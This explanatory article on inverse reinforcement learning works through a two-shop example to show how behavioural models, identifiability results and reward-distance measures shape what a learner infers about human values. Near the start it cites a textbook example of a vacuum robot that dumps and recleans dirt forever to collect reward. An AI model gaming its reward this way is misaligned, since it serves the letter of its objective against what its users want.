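# Inverse reinforcement learning as a baseline for value alignment: how its settings and its assumptions about human behaviour affect the reward it recovers

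## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what must it assume?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from its observed behaviour. It represents what the agent wants as a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to events. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers have used IRL for robots, route planning in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

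In 1964, Kalman studied essentially the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), calling it "inverse optimal control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave algorithms for solving it.

AI safety researchers care about IRL because of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to pursue what the people around it value. Objectives written by hand are easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, forever. Perhaps a machine could infer the objective from human behaviour instead. But behaviour depends on people's patience, foresight, habits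 and errors as well as on what they want, so an IRL algorithm needs a model of how these produce behaviour before it can infer anything.

### Two shops and a Markov decision process

A person at home needs groceries. One shop is a single step away. A better shop is three steps away, and the road to it splits after the first step into two streets of equal length.

Such a problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Its states are the situations the person can be in, which here are home, the points along the road and the two shops. Its actions are the moves available to the person in each state. The transition dynamics are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and here every move succeeds. The reward function assigns a number to each move, say 6 for entering the near shop, 10 for entering the far one and 0 for everything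 else. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value of a policy is the discounted reward it earns on average. To compare single actions, the field uses the optimal Q-value, Q⋆(s, a): the discounted total the person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. With s′ for the next state and E for the average over where the action may lead,

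Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ].

From home, the near shop is worth 6. The far shop's reward comes two steps later, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The optimal policy is therefore to walk to the far shop.

IRL treats the 6 and the 10 as unknown and tries to infer them from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an observer who sees a policy that was computed from an unknown reward function under some dynamics and discount factor. The observer must find a reward function as similar as possible to the true one. In practice, the observer sees only a finite list of states and actions, here a record of trips.

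Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose among them, they preferred rewards that make the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This does not remove the ambiguity, known as partial identifiability, because the other rewards still make the observed behaviour optimal.

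### Copying behaviour and learning what someone wants

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. One use of IRL is imitation. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. It could copy the expert's turns, but then it would not know what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. If it learns that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan new routes. For imitation, the reward only has to produce good behaviour, so it need not be the expert's true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's as measured by the expert's true reward, even though the algorithm may never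 recover that reward.

The other use, which includes value alignment, is to find out what the person wants, so the reward itself matters. Suppose roadworks lengthen the walk to the far shop from three steps to six. If the true reward is 10, the far shop is now worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9, slightly less than the near shop's 6, so the person prefers the near one. If the true reward is 12, the far shop is worth 7.1 and the person still prefers it. Both rewards predict a preference for the far shop before the roadworks, so a machine that only has to reproduce last month's shopping can ignore the difference. A machine that shops on the person's behalf needs the correct reward to choose the right shop after the roadworks.

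### Three models of how wants become actions

The program that infers the reward, called the learner, links reward to behaviour through a behavioural model. This model is an assumption about which policy a person with a given reward function would follow. Skalse and Abate identify three standard behavioural models, and most IRL algorithms use one of them.

The simplest assumption is optimality, which means that the person only ever takes actions with the highest Q⋆. This assumption is brittle, because a single trip to the near shop rules out every reward function under which the far shop is strictly better.

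Boltzmann rationality allows mistakes and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β · Q⋆(s, a′)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how noisy the person's choices are. They are random at β = 0 and approach optimality as β grows. The shopper goes to the far shop on 55% of trips when β = 0.1 and on 89% when β = 1. Ramachandran and Amir brought this likelihood into IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), describing the coefficient as the learner's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. They also assumed that the expert is not exploring and does not change policy over time, and most later work has kept both assumptions.

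The maximum causal entropy model builds the randomness into the goal. The person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random,

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α · H(π(sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the choice in each state (zero if the action is certain, largest if all actions are equally likely) and α is the weight of the bonus. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q-value in place of Q⋆:

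Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · α · log Σ over a′ of exp(Q_soft(s′, a′) / α) ].

The logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum, so a state with several good continuations counts for more than a state with one. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this helps in practice because the model can treat poor actions as random slips, so no set of demonstrations has probability zero. "Causal" means that the entropy of each choice depends only on what the person knows when choosing. Using entropy over whole trajectories would give the modelled person a spurious preference for actions with uncertain outcomes. Skalse and Abate defend the model on psychological grounds with the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because a person who sometimes slips does well to avoid plans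 that a slip would ruin.

The fork in the road shows how the last two models differ. Under Boltzmann rationality, the two streets don't affect the choice made at home, because only the best continuation counts. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, the fork adds 0.9 × log 2 ≈ 0.62 to the value of the far option, and the predicted share of far trips rises from 89% to 94%. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) shows the same difference with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. Its maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third, while a Boltzmann model gives the separate path one half and the other two a quarter each.

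When used to infer rewards from behaviour, the three models give different results for the same choices. Suppose the person makes ten trips, nine of them to the far shop. We fix the near shop's reward at 6 because choices at home reveal only the difference in value between the two options. An optimal person would visit both shops only if the options were equally good, so the far shop's reward must be 6 / 0.81 = 7.4. The inferred reward is 10.1 under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, and 9.3 under maximum causal entropy with α = 1.

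Real behaviour can provide some evidence for one model over another. In the 2008 study, Ziebart and colleagues fitted both kinds of noisy model to GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The most likely route under the maximum entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% under the Boltzmann model. The gap was clearer in the average log probability of withheld trips, which was −6.85 against −7.91. The maximum entropy model therefore predicted driving better, but the study could not show which model recovered the drivers' preferences, since nobody had the true preferences to compare with. The Boltzmann model also remained in use after this result, and Bajgar and colleagues still use it, and call it standard, in 2026.

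### From ten trips to a reward

Once the learner has a behavioural model, it infers the reward in a loop. With the Boltzmann model, β = 1 and the ten trips above, the loop runs as follows.

1. Propose a reward. Let the first guess for the far shop be 6, the same as the near one.
2. Compute the policy that the model predicts. The far option is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 against 6, so the predicted share of far trips is 24%.
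3. Score the demonstrations by their likelihood, the product of the probabilities that the predicted policy gives to the observed actions. For nine far trips and one near trip the logarithm of that product is −13.0, which is poor.
4. Update the reward in the direction that raises the score. The slope is 0.81 × (9 − 2.4) ≈ 5.3, the observed number of far trips minus the predicted number, scaled by the discount. A step of half the slope moves the guess to 8.7.

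The loop then repeats from the second step until the observed and predicted counts agree, which happens at 10.1 with a log-likelihood of −3.25. The taxi study used the same kind of update with 22 road features instead of one shop. The update raises a feature's weight if drivers used that feature more than the model predicted and lowers it if they used it less.

Most of the computing time goes into predicting the policy, because each new guess at the reward requires solving a new planning problem. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by searching over Q-values. Computing Q⋆ from a reward takes a full round of planning, but once Q⋆ is known, the reward for an action is just its Q⋆ minus the discounted best Q⋆ available afterwards. This let them run Bayesian IRL on raw pixels, which nobody had done before.

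The loop ends with a single reward function, and ten trips are thin evidence for a single number. The Bayesian version keeps a distribution instead. It starts from a prior P(R), the learner's opinion before any trips, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(R | trips) ∝ P(trips | R) · P(R).

If the far shop's reward could be 6, 8, 10 or 12, all equally likely at first, then after the ten trips the probabilities are 62% for 10, 30% for 12, 8% for 8 and almost zero for 6. Realistic problems have far too many candidate rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk. Each step proposes a small change to the current reward, updates the policy if it is no longer optimal, and accepts or rejects the change according to the ratio of the new reward's posterior probability to the current one's. The rewards visited form a sample from the posterior.

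They also proved that a system which must commit to one policy minimises its expected loss by acting on the mean of the posterior. In the example the mean is 10.4, which is a sensible summary of ten trips. After the roadworks, a shopping assistant acting on that mean still chooses the far shop (10.4 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 6.1), although under the true reward of 10 the near shop is better by 0.1. The full posterior does at least show that the choice between the shops was close.

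### Why this is a baseline for value alignment

IRL is the simplest complete procedure for getting an objective out of behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two objections to the naive proposal, in which a robot watches people, learns their reward function and acts on it. The first is that a robot that learns from someone's mornings that coffee is desirable should not try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the human's reward on the human's behalf. The second is that people who want to be understood will teach, explain and exaggerate, whereas IRL assumes they act as if no robot were there. Their own proposal, cooperative IRL, makes the human and the robot partners in a game. Ordinary IRL is the robot's best response in that game when the human only demonstrates.

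Later work typically keeps most of the baseline and changes one part. Bajgar and colleagues present Bayesian IRL as a way to put into practice Russell's three principles for beneficial AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate evidence about them. They keep the likelihood and change only the method of inference. Other researchers still score behaviour under a candidate reward but replace one part of the human model. Skalse and Abate list versions with hyperbolic discounting, with sensitivity to risk and with a behavioural model learned from data. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the reward models that developers fit to human preferences as a practical form of IRL.

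An objection to "IRL" is often an objection to one replaceable part of it, so it helps to know which part. Some parts are claims about the person, which can be false. Skalse and Abate expect these claims always to be somewhat false, since a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Other parts belong only to the algorithm. For example, maximum margin planning, a method in the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a margin. Its constant C sets the penalty for falling short of that margin and doesn't describe the expert.

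Some quantities are both settings and assumptions about human behaviour. The entropy weight α appears in code as a regularisation constant, but choosing its value means assuming how randomly the person acts. A prior over rewards is partly an assumption about what people tend to want. The table sorts each quantity by its main role.

| | Quantity | What the learner fixes | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
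| **Assumptions about the human** | Rationality coefficient β (or entropy weight α) | How noisy the choices are | β = 1 |
| | Discount factor γ | How much a step of delay costs the person | γ = 0.9 |
| | Planning horizon | How many steps ahead the person looks | At least three; with two, the far shop's reward is out of view |
| | Beliefs | What the person thinks each action leads to | The person knows the roads and that both shops are open |
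| | Biases | Any systematic departure from the model | None, so no habit or temptation favours the near shop |
| **Settings of the algorithm** | Reward class | Which reward functions the search may return | One number per shop, zero elsewhere |
| | Prior | How plausible each reward is before any data | 6, 8, 10 and 12 equally likely |
| | Regularisation | The penalty on large or complicated rewards | None; a penalty on size would pull 10.1 downwards |
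| | Optimiser | Starting point, step size and stopping rule | Start at 6, move half the slope, stop when the counts agree |

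## How much of a reward can behaviour reveal when the assumptions are right?

Ten trips left the far shop's reward uncertain, and more trips would narrow it down. But even with unlimited trips, so that it knows the person's policy exactly, and with the correct behavioural model, discount factor and map of the roads, the learner cannot recover a unique reward. If each move can have its own reward, infinitely many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. The earlier example reached a single figure of 10.1 only because it fixed the near shop's reward at 6 and the reward for every other move at 0, which left only the far shop's reward to estimate.

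### Three changes that keep the ranking of policies

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, takes any function Φ of states and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Let Φ be 5 at the fork in the road and 0 everywhere else. The move from home to the fork then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the move out of the fork, along either street, loses 5. From home, the far shop is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the same as before. The new reward describes someone who enjoys arriving at the fork and hates leaving it, but we couldn't distinguish that person from someone who doesn't care about the fork using any record of their trips. The same is true for every path, because the discounted extra terms always add up to −Φ of the starting state. This result relies on exponential discounting, so people who discount in other ways need a separate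 analysis.

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average fixed:

E[ R₁(s, a, S′) ] = E[ R₂(s, a, S′) ] for every state s and action a,

where S′ is the random next state. Suppose the near shop has fresh bread on half of all days, and the person finds out only on arrival. A reward of 6 for every visit and a reward of 10 with bread and 2 without it have the same average, so they lead to the same choices. Rewards for moves that never happen are completely free. A jump from home straight into the far shop could be worth a million.

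Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the rewards double, the near shop is worth 12 and the far shop 16.2, so the far shop is still better.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. This includes adding a constant to every reward, which is potential shaping with a constant Φ. A policy's value is a weighted sum: how often the policy makes each move, with later moves discounted, times the reward for that move. Shaping and redistribution add the same amount to this sum for every policy. Apart from such additions, two of these sums can rank all policies alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

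The ranking is a sensible target for IRL because it is all that planning requires. But the theorem holds for one set of transition dynamics and one γ, so its result may not hold if either changes.

### What each behavioural model pins down

Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy behaviour both reveal enough about the reward to meet this target. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that each determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which affects the ranking. A learner that knows β or α also recovers the reward's scale. At β = 1, for example, doubling the shop rewards raises the share of far trips from 89% to 99%, which the learner can observe.

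The learner gets its information from a noisy person's mistakes, because how often the person picks a worse option shows how much worse it is. With unlimited data, the learner can work out this difference for every pair of actions in every state.

A perfectly optimal person makes no mistakes and so reveals less. If staying at home is a third option, worth 0, the optimal person still always walks to the far shop. They would do the same if the near shop were worth −50, so we can't tell from the record whether the near shop is better than staying at home. Skalse and Abate proved that, except in problems with one state and two actions, there are always two rewards with the same optimal actions but different rankings of policies. A learner that assumes optimality can choose any value for each state, and then needs only a reward that makes the optimal actions reach that value and all other actions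 fall short by any amount. It also needs to see every action that ties for best. If the person breaks ties in some fixed way, behaviour may not even determine the full set of optimal policies.

So a fallible demonstrator can teach more than a perfect one, as long as the learner knows the exact form of the fallibility.

How much stays free under the maximum causal entropy model? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered this for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of states. Exactly one reward has π as its policy and v as its value function:

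r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ].

A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one per state. Behaviour reveals the total of an action's immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to, but the learner can split that total in any way.

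*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to both Cao and colleagues and the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite problems to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can also take any value wherever the policy has no chance of going.

This freedom makes no difference while the machine works in the environment where the learner watched the person, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. If the near shop starts to have bread on 90% of days instead of half, the flat reward of 6 still puts it below the far shop's 8.1, but the reward of 10 with bread and 2 without now puts it above, at 9.2. Even a tiny change in how often the near shop has bread can reverse the ranking. A reward of 1,006 with bread and −994 without also averages 6 when bread is there half the time,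 but at 51% it averages 26. With those two values swapped, the average at 51% is −14.

Skalse and Abate proved a general version. If the transition dynamics change at all, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour will rank policies in the new environment in opposite orders, or arbitrarily close to opposite. The same holds for any change in γ, provided that actions affect where the person ends up. These are worst cases over all conceivable rewards. A prior or a restricted reward class would exclude a reward of −994 for missing bread, but the transfer is then only as reliable as that prior or restriction.

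### Watching in several environments

Another remedy is to collect more varied behaviour. Suppose a second person has the same reward function as the first but less patience, with γ = 0.5. If they place no value on the fork itself, the far shop is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Under the shaped reward it is worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 + 2.5 = 4.5. With the near shop at 6 and β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts far trips 3% of the time under the original reward and 18% under the shaped one. The second person's trips can therefore distinguish two rewards that the first person's trips never could.

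Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under two sufficiently different environments or discount factors determines the reward up to an added constant, if a consistent reward exists. Their condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. For each action a, let Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² be the matrices of probabilities of moving between states in the two environments, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the corresponding discount factors. The test puts I − γ₁Tₐ¹ and I − γ₂Tₐ² side by side for each action, then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

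The earlier *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the learner design the environments in which it observes the demonstrator. If the learner can choose any environment, a small number is enough to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. Because the paper assumes an optimal demonstrator, the scale of the reward stays unknown, as well as the additive constant.

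These are strong results, but they need several things to go right:

- Cao and Rolland both assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it may also depend on where the action leads, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under all dynamics with the same γ, so rearranging the roads will never expose it.
- Some rewards never affect a choice. Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of everything else, no number of demonstrators identifies the reward. A liking for sunshine doesn't show up in anyone's shopping. This gap is harmless unless the machine can change the weather.
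- The environments must differ by enough. Cao and colleagues note that the calculation amounts to solving linear equations, and if these are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

Rolland and colleagues also show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features makes it easier to identify, and that using fewer features makes it easier still. As before, an assumption about the reward supplies information that the data cannot.

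### When the demonstrator is not optimal

The results so far require an exact model of the person's choices. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only a bound ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible value. Their method keeps the feasible reward set, meaning every reward that satisfies all the bounds, rather than picking a single reward by likelihood.

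In the shop example, the near shop's reward is again fixed at 6, and the far shop's reward is F. One person makes nine far trips in ten and, by assumption, loses at most 0.5 per trip on average. If the far shop is better, the average loss is 0.1 × (0.81F − 6). If the near shop is better, it is 0.9 × (6 − 0.81F). Limiting the loss to at most 0.5 in either case puts F between 6.7 and 13.6. A second person with the same wants goes to each shop half the time and is assumed to lose at most 1.2 per trip on average, which puts F between 4.4 and 10.4. Together, the two people's data put F between 6.7 and 10.4. Although the second person is a poor guide to good shopping, adding their data removes almost half of the range left by the first person's.

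In larger problems each bound becomes a set of linear inequalities. A reward r satisfies the bound if there is some function v with v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, and the demonstrator's value is within ε of v's average over the starting states. Adding a demonstrator adds inequalities, so the set of rewards that satisfy them all either shrinks or stays the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to their ε, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited.

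They also bound the remaining error, measured as the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. This error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and has a small ε. It can also be small when no demonstrator is near-optimal, as long as every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound. They also construct datasets on which a maximum entropy method, with its noise levels set from the same bounds, has a fixed error no matter how tight the feasible-set guarantee becomes. These datasets prove that such failures can happen, but not that they are common.

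If ε is too small, the feasible set can exclude the true reward. For example, if the second shopper's bound had been 1.0 when their true loss was 1.05, the range would have ended at 9.9 and excluded the true value of 10. The bounds have to come from a source other than the behaviour, because behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors. The feasible set also contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, so the learner needs another rule for choosing a reward from the set. The guarantee covers only which policy is optimal, not the full ranking that Boltzmann behaviour provides.

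### Measuring how close two rewards are

If many rewards are equivalent, a learner's score should not depend on which of them it returns. Euclidean distance, the obvious measure, does not meet this requirement. For example, if each outing is a single choice between staying at home, the near shop and the far shop, with rewards R = (0, 6, 8.1), then the distance between R and 10R is 90.7, although both rank the options identically. 0.01R and −0.01R rank the options in opposite orders, but the distance between them is only 0.2. Euclidean distance between parameters is meaningful only when the reward class and the scale are fixed in advance.

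Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change its correlation with another reward, but shaping can. Across the six moves in the full road map, the original reward has a correlation of 0.86 with the reward shaped by a potential of 5 at the fork. With a potential of 50, the correlation drops to 0.39, although the two rewards are still equivalent.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, fixed this with the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form:

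C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, A and S′ are states and an action drawn independently at random. Any potential added to R cancels out of this expression. The EPIC distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of moves. Gleave and colleagues proved that the reward lost by following the optimal policy for the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ the size of the true reward, and K a measure of how well the chosen moves cover those the two optimal policies make. At γ = 0.9 the constant is already 160 before K and ‖R‖ come in, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances.

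EPIC does not use the transition dynamics. This is useful when a machine will work in an unknown environment, but it means that the EPIC distance also depends on rewards for impossible moves. For example, the reward of a million for jumping straight to the far shop changes the distance without affecting anyone's behaviour. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such moves because the learner never saw them, and proposes a variant that draws next states from the real dynamics. The paper gives no bound on the reward lost for this variant.

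Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) used the ranking theorem to build *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions. Each distance is computed by removing the three harmless changes and measuring the difference that remains.

1. Remove shaping and redistribution. Choose any fixed policy π, let V be its value function under R, and replace R(s, a, s′) with E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V by exactly Φ, so it cancels. If π picks among the three options at random, this step subtracts the mean of 4.7 and turns R into (−4.7, 1.3, 3.4).
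2. Remove scale. Divide by the length of the result, here 5.94, to get (−0.79, 0.22, 0.57). If the first step gave zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two standardised rewards.

The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Rewards at right angles are unrelated and give a result of √2/2 ≈ 0.71. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives about 0.5 for this case, which is inconsistent with its own definition. According to the paper, almost all pairs of rewards are close to the value for right angles, so a learner that scores 0.7 has done no better than chance.

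A STARC distance between the learned and true rewards gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from relying on the learned reward. Consider switching from one policy to another that scores at least as well under the learned reward. The loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switch, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property when loss is measured this way, and it tracked worst-case loss less closely in the experiments of Skalse and colleagues.

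One way to test a learned reward is to let a machine act on it and measure how much it loses, which is called regret. Regret is what matters in the end, but training a policy takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. The last row of the table compares R with a reward that swaps the values of home and the near shop, (6, 0, 8.1).

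| Rewards compared | Euclidean distance | STARC distance | Regret, as a share of the best-to-worst gap | Same, once the far shop closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and 10R | 90.7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01R and −0.01R | 0.2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| R and the same with F = 12 | 1.6 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |
| R and the swapped reward | 8.5 | 0.71 | 0% | 100% |

The swapped reward passes the practical test perfectly because the machine goes to the far shop under either reward. When that shop closes, the machine stays at home and the person gets no groceries. Gleave and colleagues give the same warning using an example with three abstract states. STARC detects this error in advance because it compares the whole ranking, including options that the best policy never uses.

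A STARC distance doesn't detect every error of this kind, because it is calculated for one environment. The distance between the two bread rewards is 0 when the shop has bread half the time, and greater than 0 at any other probability.

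## What if the learner misjudges how noisy the human is?

The previous section mostly assumed that the learner knows β. In practice, researchers have to choose a value, and many simply use 1. The harm from a wrong choice can range from none to severe, depending on how much data the learner has and how the reward will be used.

### With unlimited data, only the scale changes

Take a choice between two options, A and B, whose rewards differ by Δ. Under Boltzmann rationality the person chooses A with probability

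P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

With unlimited choices the learner knows P(A) exactly, and can solve for

βΔ = log( P(A) / P(B) ).

The probability of choosing A depends only on the product of β and Δ. If the person chooses A 88% of the time, the product is 2. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that A is better by 2, and one that assumes β = 4 infers that A is better by 0.5. Both correctly infer that A is better. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity among players of a game, in which a careful player with little at stake behaves like a careless player with a lot at stake.

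The same argument applies to an MDP. If the true β is twice the assumed one, the learner infers differences between Q-values that are twice their true size. The reward is computed from the Q-values, so it is doubled too, up to potential shaping. In the maximum causal entropy model, doubling both the reward and the entropy weight α doubles the objective, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

Skalse and Abate proved that, in both models, misjudging how noisy the person is preserves the ranking of all policies, and that no other error about the person's behaviour does. The person's β may depend on the reward function, as it would for someone who takes more care when more is at stake, but it must be the same in every state.

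They also proved a weaker but broader guarantee. A Boltzmann learner recovers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. This guarantee doesn't cover people who value randomness for its own sake, because they may not take the best action most often. If the near shop were worth 8.4 and the far shop 8.1, the near shop would be better, but under the entropy model with α = 1 the fork in the road would still lead people to choose the far shop more often. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no protection against any error.

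A learner can't separate the scale of the reward from the noise using behaviour alone, so some researchers fix the noise level instead of estimating it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets the temperature, which is 1/β, to 1 and reports rewards in the resulting units.

### With ten choices, β sets the weight of the evidence

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses equally likely, "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1". It sees ten choices, six for A and four for B. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(β), and each choice of B divides them by the same amount, so the posterior odds are exp(2β). The probability that A is better is 73% if the learner assumes β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and over 99.99% at β = 5.

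All three learners favour A, but a learner with a higher β needs fewer such choices to overturn a prior that favours B. If the prior odds had been four to one in favour of B, the probability of A would be 40% at β = 0.5, 65% at β = 1 and 99.98% at β = 5.

We would expect a 60:40 split from someone with β = 0.4. By chance, such a person favours the worse option in about one of every six batches of ten choices. After seeing such a batch, a learner that assumes β = 5 would be almost certain that the worse option is better.

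The same learner would get no warning that its assumed β was wrong. At β = 5, the person should make a mistake less than once in a hundred choices, whichever option is better, so a 6–4 split should occur less than once in a million batches. But Bayes' theorem only compares the two hypotheses with each other, so the posterior doesn't show that both fit the data badly. Detecting the error requires a separate check of whether the assumed β fits the data.

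With more than two candidates, a wrong β can also change which one the learner ranks first. The table repeats the calculation for the ten shopping trips, nine to the far shop and one to the near shop, with the near shop's reward fixed at 6. Suppose the far shop's true reward is 10 and the true β is 1.

| Assumed β | P(far shop = 6) | P(8) | P(10), the truth | P(12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 9% | 27% | 62% |
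| 1 | almost 0 | 8% | 62% | 30% |
| 5 | almost 0 | over 99.9% | 0.07% | almost 0 |

In the first and last rows, the learner's β is wrong by the same factor, but assuming too little noise does much more harm. If the learner assumes too much noise, the true reward stays plausible enough for more trips to restore confidence in it. If it assumes too little, it nearly rules out the true reward after one trip. When the far shop's reward is 10, going to the near shop gives the person 2.1 less reward, and someone with β = 5 would make a mistake that large about once in 36,000 choices. With a reward of 8, the same trip is only a small mistake, so the learner favours 8.

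### When the scale matters

Even with unlimited data, rescaling the reward is harmless only if the learner can rescale all of it and nothing else depends on its size.

The shop example breaks this condition, because the near shop's reward is fixed at 6. If the person chooses the far shop on nine trips in ten, however many trips the learner observes, the learner infers a reward for the far shop of 12.8 if it assumes β = 0.5, 10.1 if it assumes β = 1 and 8.8 if it assumes β = 2. After the roadworks, the far shop is worth the walk only if its reward is above 10.2, so a learner that assumes β = 0.5 sends a shopping assistant to the far shop, while a learner that assumes either of the higher values sends it to the near one. If the learner had inferred both rewards from how often the person preferred each shop to staying at home, both would have scaled together and the decision would have been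 the same for any β. The problem therefore arises whenever a machine weighs an inferred reward against something with a known size, such as a risk of injury or a price, and halving the assumed β doubles the price that the machine will pay on the person's behalf.

A bound on the size of the reward can also prevent the learner from compensating for a wrong noise level. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume a limit on the length of the reward weight vector. They show that a wrong noise level amounts to a rescaled reward, provided the rescaled weights stay within that limit. If the weights would exceed it, the learner has to distort the reward to explain the behaviour.

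Villin and colleagues also consider a machine that, like the person in the maximum entropy model, keeps some randomness in its own policy. Suppose the person has β = 1, and the machine both learns and plans with β = 2. The inferred reward is half the true one. At the choice between 6 and 8.1, the halved reward and doubled β cancel, so the machine copies the person and goes to the near shop on 11% of trips, compared with 1.5% if it had the true reward. For small mismatches, the loss is at most a constant times (true β / assumed β − 1)², and more demonstrations do not remove it. A machine that always takes the best action does not incur this loss.

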